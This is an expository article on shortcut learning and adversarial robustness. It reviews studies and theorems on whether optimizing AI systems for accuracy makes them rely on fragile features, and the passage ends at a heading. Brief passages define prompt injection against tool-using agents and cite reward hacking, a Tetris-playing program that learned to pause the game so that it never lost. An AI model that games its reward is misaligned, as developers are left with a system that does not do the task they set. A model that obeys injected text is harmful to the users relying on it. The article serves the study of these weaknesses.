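# Whether specializing AI systems for capability makes them depend on narrow inputs that attackers can exploit

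## What it means for an AI system to depend on a narrow input

A machine-learning system can reach the right answer by relying on an incidental part of its input, and anyone who controls that part may then control the answer. Researchers have found such dependencies in image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models. Many people suspect that specialization makes them worse, because a system that developers optimize heavily for one kind of performance may come to rely on a few cues or tools that an outsider can tamper with.

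The usual illustration is a classifier (a program that assigns labels to pictures) that recognizes cows by the grass behind them. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, submitted photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. The service labelled another seaside picture "mammal" but not "cow". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment in which a neural network learns from pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network can get most of its training pictures right by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on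 a cow on a sandy beach. The story rests only on a few tagged photographs and this thought experiment, although retellings can give the impression that somebody trained a cow classifier and measured its failures. Better evidence exists for the general effect.

A *feature* is any property of an input that a system can compute and use, such as the curve of a horn or the amount of green. The *training distribution* is the population from which the training examples come, including how often things appear together. In the cow and camel pictures, green is correlated with the label "cow". This is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical tie between a feature and the right answer that the task does not require, since a cow on sand is still a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, a criterion that covers much the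 same correlations.

A decision rule built on such a link is a *shortcut*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Unlike an overfitted rule, which works only on the training examples, a shortcut also works on new examples from the same distribution. It fails when the distribution changes, while the intended solution keeps working. They acknowledge that what counts as "intended" depends on the observer. In one of their examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

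Researchers use "shortcut" in different senses. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), some use it for features that fail when the distribution shifts, some for features with no causal link to the label, and some for features that an adversary can easily disturb. From here on, "shortcut" has the first sense, the one Geirhos and colleagues gave it. Whether an adversary can disturb a feature is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

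### Why training picks up the grass

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so as to lower its average loss. For $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct label $y_i$, the average loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's output and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. Nothing in the formula separates horns from meadows. If most cow pictures show pasture and few other pictures do, then shifting the output toward "cow" whenever a picture is green lowers the penalty on many examples and raises it on few, and the average falls. As Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, point out, a model can improve its score by using any correlation between images and labels that generalizes to the test set.

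Arjovsky and colleagues have a small numerical example in which one can watch this happen. A quantity $Y$ equals a cause $X_1$ plus noise, and the cause and the noise each have variance $\sigma^2$. A third quantity $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus a little noise of variance 1, so it is a by-product of $Y$ and has no influence on it. The formula that predicts $Y$ with the smallest average squared error is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2$$

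With $\sigma^2 = 10$, about 9 percent of the weight falls on the cause and 91 percent on the by-product. This predictor is very accurate while $X_2$ keeps tracking $Y$, with an average squared error of 0.91, against 10 for the rule that uses the cause alone. But if somebody sets $X_2$ to a million without changing $Y$, the prediction jumps to roughly 909,000, while the prediction from the cause alone stays the same.

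In that example the by-product carries information that the cause lacks. In a clear photograph of a cow, however, the animal's shape is enough to identify it, so a network's reliance on grass needs another explanation. Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks learn the easiest solution, which depends on the network's design and training method as well as the data. The most common loss for classification also produces little further learning once a network has found one simple predictor. Li and colleagues tracked what a network learned as it was trained to sort handwritten digits into two groups, with the color of the digit as a shortcut. The network learned color almost immediately, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the reliance on color, while smaller training batches weakened it, so the same data can produce a strong or weak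 dependency.

### Attacks, agents and kinds of specialization

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes examples of stop signs that models classified as speed limit signs and people in glasses whom security systems misidentified. Geirhos and colleagues attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcut learning, because the tiny alterations act on patterns, called "non-robust features", that predict the label well in ordinary pictures.

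*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions with their answers. The model keeps much of what it learned from its earlier, broader training.

In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a numerical reward rather than correct labels, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Systems trained this way can also learn shortcuts, which is called reward hacking. One program that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game, which kept it from losing.

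An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as web search or code execution. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input, so that input can contain a stranger's web page alongside the user's request. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in the page or the tool output, and the model treats it as an instruction.

*Specialization* means further optimizing a system for a narrower goal, and it covers at least four different practices. Researchers tune image classifiers for a benchmark, a fixed test with a score, and the obvious comparison is with classifiers that score lower. A Go program may learn only Go, from scratch, so it has no general-purpose ancestor for a before-and-after comparison. Companies fine-tune general language models for a field such as medicine or a role such as customer support, and the parent model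 usually remains available to test. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to models that can use tools, which could change how much the models rely on those tools. Evidence about one of these practices may not apply to the others.

### Three tests

The suspicion that specialization creates exploitable dependencies bundles together three claims, and a study can support one of them while leaving the others untouched.

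An AI system *relies* on a cue if changing only that cue changes the system's output, even though the right answer stays the same. Xiao and colleagues tested for this using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and insect, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from other pictures of the same class, others from a class chosen at random. Cutting and pasting left the same marks on both sets, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects how much the models used the background to identify the class. For models trained on all of ImageNet, that difference was 6 to 14 percentage points.

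Newer models still show the effect. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects into less and less related scenes. Accuracy fell in all 35 models, by about 9 to 19 points between the most and the least related scenes. The object still matters far more than its surroundings. Showing it on a blank or noisy background lowered the models' accuracy by only 12 to 16 points compared with the original photograph, whereas six representative models shown the background alone named the missing object 13.3 percent of the time. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, recognition improved as the mismatch grew.

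A drop in accuracy in a new setting does not by itself pass this test. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on animal pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten sites. It mislabelled 19 percent of test pictures from those sites and 41 percent from nine new ones. The new sites had different backgrounds, but the camera, angle and light can also differ between sites. When they cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the error rate was still higher at the new sites, at 20 percent compared with 8 percent at the original ones. The background may well account for part of the gap, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

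Li and colleagues measure how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose a classifier labels pictures as cow or camel, and the possible shortcut is the background. Among pairs of pictures with the same animal on different backgrounds, $a$ is the share to which the classifier gives two different labels. Among pairs with different animals on the same background, $b$ is the share to which it gives the same label. The shortcut bias is $(a+b)/2$, which is 0 if the classifier relies entirely on the animal and 1 if it relies entirely on the background. They also prove that, if a task has a feature that determines the right answer, every classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100 percent has some shortcut relative to that feature. Finding that a model has "a shortcut" is therefore barely informative. Experiments are informative when researchers choose a specific cue beforehand and vary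 it.

*Exploitability* means that an adversary can set the cue with realistic resources and gain by doing so. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a claim of exploitability is incomplete until it specifies them. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5 percent of their cut-out objects, at least one background made the classifier output the background's class. The most effective insect background made the classifier label 52 percent of the non-insect objects as insects. A well-chosen background can therefore have a large effect, but an attacker would have to be able to replace everything around the object and try many replacements, and these results don't establish what the attacker would gain.

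*Attribution* means that the reliance is absent or weaker in a comparable, less specialized system. Xiao and colleagues also come close to making this comparison. When the background's class became random, a ResNet-50, a common network design, lost 14.3 points if it had trained only on pictures in the nine classes and 6.0 points if it had trained on all of ImageNet. Narrower training went with more reliance on backgrounds, but the reason remains unexplained. Training on finer categories shrank the loss by only 2.3 points in a follow-up experiment, and extra data made no noticeable difference. Models with higher ImageNet scores also tended to be *less* easily misled by backgrounds, which is evidence against blaming the reliance on optimization for the benchmark.

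The cow classifier can pass one test and fail another. Suppose it passes the test of reliance, so that the label "cow" disappears when the same cow stands on sand. If it is only used to sort somebody's holiday pictures, nobody gains from the flaw and it fails the test of exploitability. If a government instead pays farmers for every photograph in which the classifier finds a cow, a farmer can photograph empty meadows and collect the payment. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar error, in which a network may label an empty, lush hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The classifier is the same in both cases, and only the incentives and the choice of pictures differ. It could still fail the test of attribution. The tagging service that missed the cow by the sea was a general one, with labels for water and people as well as livestock. If a cows-only classifier did no worse than that service,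 specialization would have added nothing to the problem.

### Why ordinary test scores miss the dependency

Developers normally shuffle their data and set part of it aside as a test. The test pictures then come from the same distribution as the training pictures, so if cows stand on grass in the training pictures, they also do in the test pictures. Two rules that give the same answers on all pictures from this distribution get the same score, even if they would behave very differently on other pictures.

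Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Scores on pictures with the original arrangement could not have shown whether the network used location, shape or pixel count.

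Arjovsky and colleagues blame the practice of shuffling together data from different sources. If cows stand on pasture in 80 percent of the pictures from one country and 90 percent of those from another, the difference suggests that the link between cows and green is unstable. Shuffling the pictures together hides that difference. The makers of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, did this when they mixed different groups of writers evenly across its training and test sets.

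The two ResNet-50 networks show the same problem with real photographs. They scored 96.2 and 96.3 percent on unaltered pictures from the nine classes, but one lost more than twice as much accuracy as the other when the backgrounds became uninformative. A network that depends more on backgrounds can even score higher on ordinary photographs. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with randomized backgrounds, it beat its conventionally trained counterpart by 17.3 points on pictures of that kind but did worse on the original photographs.

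## Whether theory says the most accurate model must use fragile features

Resisting a misleading cue can reduce ordinary accuracy, as it did for the network trained on randomized backgrounds. Theorists have constructed tasks in which this loss is unavoidable, because every model above a certain accuracy must rely on features that an attacker can reverse. No one has proved that recognizing animals or reading text is such a task. Several theorems show that the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness can arise from an overly simple model, too little data or the training process.

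### A forest planted for the expected sparks

The suspicion that optimization causes fragility is older than modern neural networks. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998) argued that systems shaped by design or evolution for high performance withstand the disturbances they have adapted to but are hypersensitive to others. Their model is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each site is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one site. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring trees. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees after a spark.

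In a randomly planted forest, adding trees raises the yield only up to a critical density. Beyond that density, most of the trees form one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly everything. Carlson and Doyle used an algorithm to plant trees one at a time, placing each where it raised the expected yield most, given a map of where sparks tend to fall. The resulting forests had yields above 0.9. Firebreaks divided them into compact stands, small where sparks were common and large where they were rare.

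A smaller example shows where the weakness comes from. Suppose a planner must divide 1,200 trees into 12 stands. Half the trees are in the west and half in the east, but 99 percent of sparks fall in the west. The best plan is to make 11 equal stands in the west and leave the east as one. An average fire then burns 60 trees, compared with 100 if the planner makes six equal stands on each side. If sparks begin to fall equally often on both sides, the average rises to 327 in the optimized forest and stays at 100 in the even one. An arsonist who chose the spot could burn 600 trees in the optimized forest and 100 in the even one.

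Carlson and Doyle found the same pattern on their grid. When sparks fell uniformly on a forest optimized for a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, large fires became more frequent than small ones. A single misplaced tree in a firebreak also let the fire through. Randomly planted forests have neither weakness, although their fires are larger on average.

Part of this carries over to trained models. Training minimizes the average loss over the training distribution, much as the planting algorithm maximizes the average yield over the expected sparks, and neither procedure optimizes for events that almost never occur, such as a deliberately altered picture. On the grid, every firebreak takes up a site that could have held a tree, so extra protection reduces yield. The analogy may fail here, because a classifier that resists tampering could also be the most accurate one available. Carlson and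 Doyle warn that their model does not realistically represent any specific system. The forest model shows that optimizing for expected conditions can create a weakness, but whether protecting a classifier must reduce its accuracy needs a separate proof.

### What makes a feature fragile

Such a proof needs a definition of fragility. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave one for tasks with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. In their framework a feature $f$ is any function that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

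$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so its average measures how well the feature predicts. Now let an attacker add any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$. The feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful* if it still predicts after the most damaging permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

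A *useful, non-robust feature* satisfies the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the permitted set of changes. If attackers may change each pixel only by a barely visible amount, the greenness of a meadow is a robust feature, because no such change turns green into beige. Greenness is still a shortcut, and an attacker who may replace the whole background can easily reverse it. A faint texture that people do not notice can be non-robust even if it predicts the label in every new collection of photographs.

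Standard training does not optimize for robustness. *Adversarial training* computes the loss on the most damaging permitted version of each training input. Ilyas and colleagues note that their definition of a useful non-robust feature is a little too broad, since a useful robust feature combined with a useless non-robust one could satisfy it. They leave open whether attacks also exploit other weaknesses, but their experiments with relabelled pictures indicate that ordinary networks do use non-robust features.

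### A task in which accuracy requires fragility

A year earlier, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presented a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each normally distributed with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1.

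A single weak feature is nearly worthless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2 percent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at $0.03y$ but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The average now has the wrong sign only if it lands three standard deviations from its mean, so

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \Pr[\mathcal{N}(0.03,\ 0.01^2) > 0] \approx 0.999$$

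The average is therefore right about 99.9 percent of the time and easily beats the strong feature.

Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06, which is small compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1. Shifting all the weak features by 0.06 away from the correct label moves their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, a change of six times the average's standard deviation. The accuracy of a classifier that uses this average falls to about 0.1 percent. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack.

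The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues quantify the difference. After scaling to variance 1, the average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95 on ordinary inputs and $-0.95$ under attack, while the strong feature has 0.90 and 0.84. A procedure that uses only ordinary inputs will therefore favor the average.

A cleverer classifier might combine the two sources, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that this doesn't help much. Let $p$ be the probability that the strong feature is right. Any classifier with a clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered inputs) of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy (its accuracy under attack) of at most

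$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$. A classifier that is 96 percent accurate on clean inputs can be at most 76 percent accurate under attack. The limit falls to 19 percent for a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on clean inputs, and to 1.9 percent for one that is 99.9 percent accurate.

The proof rests on the fact that the attacked weak features look exactly like the weak features of the opposite class. Let $A$ be the rate at which the classifier goes against both sources when they indicate the same label, and $B$ the rate at which it sides with the strong feature when they disagree. On clean inputs the weak features indicate the right label, so

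$$\text{clean error} = pA + (1-p)B$$

The attack makes the weak features indicate the wrong label. The classifier is then right if it sides with a correct strong feature, or if it goes against both sources when both are wrong:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = pB + (1-p)A$$

A clean accuracy of 99 percent requires $0.05B$ to be at most 0.01, so $B$ can be at most 0.2 and the classifier must follow the weak features in at least 80 percent of disagreements. This works on clean inputs, where disagreements occur 5 percent of the time and the weak features are right. Under attack, disagreements occur 95 percent of the time and the weak features are wrong, but the classifier cannot distinguish the two situations.

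This proves that the most accurate model must use fragile features, but only in the constructed task. The proof covers every possible classifier and holds even with unlimited data. It depends on the only robust feature being wrong 5 percent of the time, and on the attacker being able to change inputs enough to turn the weak features of one class into those of the other. In such a task, specializing for accuracy does make a model depend on features that attackers can exploit. Raising clean accuracy from 95 to 99 percent lowers the best attainable robust accuracy from 95 to 19 percent.

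Tsipras and colleagues also show that ordinary training produces a model that depends on fragile features. In a version of their setup where the weak features are slightly more informative, a standard linear classifier reaches more than 99 percent clean accuracy but less than 1 percent robust accuracy. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature.

### Whether real classes overlap

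Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes are too far apart for such an attack. They searched four collections for the closest pair of training pictures from different classes, excluding a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

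| Collection | Usual limit on attacks | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animal photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

They then prove that if all classes lie at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker may move each input by up to $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other, so after the attack it is at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from the others. Its own class is still the nearest, except for a possible tie when both distances equal $r$. In all four collections, the smallest distance between classes is more than twice the usual attack limit. Yang and colleagues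 conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

The nearest-class argument depends on the classes themselves being separate, which measurements on a finite set of examples cannot establish. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but it is more serious than they suggest. The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same measurement, because random points with thousands of coordinates are nearly always far apart, whether or not their classes overlap. In a sample of tens of thousands of examples, even the closest pair with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features. That is over thirty times the distance of 0.12 that the argument needs, but no accurate and robust classifier exists for this data.

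A better reason to expect robust classifiers to exist is that people still recognize pictures after changes too small to see. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a good robust classifier is possible, but not that one can match the most accurate machine.

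When classes do overlap, a conflict can arise simply because some features are less noisy than others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model receives labelled examples as part of its input and classifies a new point, which an attacker may have moved. In every task, the two classes are overlapping clouds of normally distributed points. If the features vary independently, the most accurate rule gives feature $i$ the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, where $\mu_i$ is its average signal and $\lambda_i$ its variance. The most robust rule uses $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$, where $\tau$ grows with the distance the attacker may move the point.

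Suppose one measurement has a signal of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a signal of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. On their own, the two predict the label equally well. The most accurate rule for combining them is right 92 percent of the time. It gives the second measurement ten times the weight of the first because the second has much less noise. An attacker who can move the input by a distance of 0.51 cuts this accuracy to about 1 percent, mostly by changing the second measurement. The rule most robust to this attack gives the first measurement about five times the weight of the second. It is right 85 percent of the time on clean inputs and 69 percent under attack.

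Kumano proves that standard training in this setting falls short of the best possible robust accuracy even with unlimited tasks and examples. The result assumes that the directions carrying the signal differ in variance. If they all have the same variance, the accurate and robust rules are the same and the shortfall disappears. The theorem therefore shows that the most accurate model must use fragile features in a family of tasks. Differences in noise are easier to imagine in real data than 10,000 identical weak features, but the family consists of normally distributed classes with the same underlying signal and noise in every task, and the shortfall may be small in some cases. Kumano also proves that adversarial training across many tasks can approach the best robust accuracy on new tasks of the same kind, without further adversarial training for each one. Under some additional conditions,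 the model still loses some accuracy.

The size of the conflict depends on how far the attacker can move an input. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the boundaries that the most accurate and most robust classifiers draw between two classes, allowing boundaries of any shape. For an attack limit of $\varepsilon$, the two boundaries lie within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of each other, or within a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the accurate boundary is smooth. In the example with two measurements, lowering the attack limit from 0.51 to 0.01 brings the robust rule's weights to about 1 and 9, close to the accurate rule's 1 and 10.

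The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, so more flexible models do not escape it, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The two papers' results are compatible because they concern attacks of different sizes. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack is large enough to move one class onto the other, whereas the bound of Morris and colleagues is informative when attacks are small compared with the distances that matter in the data.

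The geometric result assumes that the classifier is unrestricted and that one class becomes clearly more common than the other away from the boundary between them. It shows that robustness can, in principle, require only a small shift in that boundary, but it does not directly measure the effect on accuracy. Ignoring constants, the guarantee for finding the robust boundary from finite data requires between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ examples for inputs with only ten dimensions and an attack limit of 0.1.

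### Models that are too simple or too small

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a given type of model may be unable to represent it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example where each of many features equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With enough features, a classifier that adds them up is almost always right. But each feature contributes an average advantage of only 0.02, which an attacker who may change every feature by 0.5 can easily outweigh. Nakkiran proves that this attack makes every linear classifier (one that adds up weighted features) wrong a sizeable share of the time. A classifier that first rounds each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes the attack and loses no accuracy.

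The conflict in this example comes entirely from the restriction to linear classifiers. The example shows that current models may trade accuracy for robustness because they are too simple, even though the task does not require it. Rounding would not protect a classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' task, because the weak features there vary continuously and the attack leaves no trace to remove.

In Nakkiran's other example, the input contains a string of bits and a faint copy of the answer, and the answer is a function of the bits that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier reads the faint copy and is always right. An attacker can erase the copy, and then the only way to find the answer is to compute the function. A robust classifier exists, but it would be too slow to be practical for all but short strings. Nakkiran considers such extreme tasks unlikely in nature, but a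 function that is merely too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect on those networks.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a general relation between robustness and model size. They measure fragility by the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in its input that caused it. Suppose a model with $k$ adjustable parameters fits $n$ training examples, each consisting of $d$ numbers, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Then, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the noise,

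$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{k}}$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them with a small $L$ takes about $nd$.

The proof is a counting argument. In the high-dimensional data the theorem covers, a function with a small $L$ has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the probability that any one such function matches $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $k$ parameters can represent roughly $e^k$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if $k$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this gives the formula above.

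Bubeck and Sellke tried the formula on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Each image has 784 pixels, but neighboring pixels are so closely related that the effective number of dimensions is much lower, perhaps 15 to 150. The formula then requires roughly one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust networks for MNIST began to work well at between 200,000 and three million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggested 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative.

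Their theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits some of it. Without noise, a small model could be smooth and perfectly accurate. When there is noise, developers can sometimes avoid the problem by stopping training before the model fits it. The other main assumptions are a limit on the size of the parameters and *isoperimetry*, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant on the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops two of the original assumptions, one at a time. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further data distributions, models with several outputs, and examples that depend on earlier ones.

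The law sets a minimum size for a robust model, but reaching that size does not guarantee robustness, since large models can also have large Lipschitz constants. The law is also relevant to one kind of specialization, *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation improves the trade-off between size and robustness by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large model, so a small model that fits noisy data cannot simply inherit the large model's robustness.

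### Scarce data and the course of training

A trade-off can also appear when a perfect, robust rule exists and the model can represent it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved this for linear prediction with more weights than examples in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Many sets of weights then fit the examples perfectly, and the learner they analyzed uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

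A case with three inputs shows how an extra training example can make a model less accurate, even when the example is correct. Suppose the true weights on the first two inputs are 1 and 0, and the only training example reveals the third weight. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the first two to 0. Now add an example in which the first two inputs are both 1 and the third is 0, with its correct answer of 1. The smallest first two weights that fit are now 0.5 and 0.5. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now off by 0.5. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.75.

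Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, so it can lower accuracy in the same way. The loss occurs because there are too few examples and training favours small weights. It disappears once there are enough examples to determine all the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that robust self-training, which uses unlabelled examples to keep the robust model's predictions close to those of the standard model, removes the loss in their linear setting. Accuracy can therefore fall after adversarial training even when accuracy and robustness do not conflict in the task itself.

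Experiments conflict on whether more training data reduces the drop in accuracy caused by adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop shrank as the training set grew, and they suggest that it could disappear with infinite data. Tsipras and colleagues had found the opposite trend on several datasets, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved accuracy with few examples but reduced it with many. Extrapolation to infinite data is therefore weak evidence either way. There is better evidence that existing methods cause part of the drop. When Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to one robust training method on SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 92.4 to 95.2 percent and robust accuracy from 51.4 to 55.2 percent.

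Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyze how a simple two-layer network trains on a model of image data. Each picture in this model consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust one, such as a faint texture. Li and Li prove that the network can have almost no loss by relying on either the robust features or the non-robust ones, and that *gradient descent*, the usual step-by-step training method, leads from a random starting point to the non-robust solution. The trained network classifies almost all ordinary pictures correctly but is almost always wrong under attack.

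Early in training, how fast the network learns a feature depends on the feature's strength in each patch, cubed and summed over the patches. In one simulation, a single patch had the robust feature at strength 2 and fifteen patches had the non-robust feature at strength 1. The sums were 8 and 15, so the network learned the non-robust feature faster. Once that feature gave the right answers, the network learned little more. Under adversarial training, the network also began with the non-robust feature. After about 150 of the 1,000 passes through the data, the attacks had removed the benefit of strengthening it further, and the robust feature took over.

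The result assumes that non-robust features are spread over enough patches to make up for their weakness. If the robust feature in the simulation had strength 3, its sum would be 27 and the assumption would fail. Li and Li report that networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN also learn mainly non-robust features, which suggests that the assumption is not far-fetched. However, the proof covers only the two-layer network and the artificial data.

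In this theorem, unlike that of Tsipras and colleagues, an accurate network need not be fragile. A robust network would score just as well on ordinary pictures, but standard training fails to find it. This weakens the case that fragility comes from pursuing the last few points of accuracy. The network in this analysis learns its fragile features early, so stopping training sooner would produce a less accurate network that still depended on them.

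## Experiments on what attacks on image classifiers exploit

A tiny alteration can make a classifier mislabel a picture for two reasons. It may change a pattern that helps predict labels in ordinary pictures, or it may trigger a fault peculiar to one trained network. Training for accuracy encourages the first kind of weakness, because relying on those patterns lowers the loss, but better training might remove the second kind without reducing accuracy. Researchers have found attacks of both kinds, often against the same network.

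Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and an attack called projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the network's loss, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that favors a wrong label, and repeats this many times. Whenever the total change exceeds a set limit, the attacker shrinks it. Ilyas and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so spreading a change of this size evenly alters each number by only about 0.009.

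### Training on filtered pictures

Ilyas and colleagues first asked whether an ordinarily trained network would become robust if its training pictures lacked useful non-robust features, the predictive patterns that a small change can reverse. Nobody can edit such features by hand, so they used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each training picture, say of a ship, they recorded the activity in the network's last layer before the output. They then took a random training picture, say of a dog, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activity as the ship. They labeled the result "ship" and added it to a new training set.

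Because the starting picture was chosen at random, any remaining trace of the dog could not help predict the label. A network trained on the new set could benefit only from features that the robust network used. As a control, they built a second set the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives the percentage of normal test pictures that each network classified correctly, with and without an attack.

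| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Filtered by the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Filtered by the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5 to 48.2 percent, so at least part of the weakness comes from the data. Networks of other designs showed the same pattern, so the filtered pictures probably did not just encode the first network's weights. But filtering protected the networks much less than adversarial training did.

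### Wrong labels that teach the right ones

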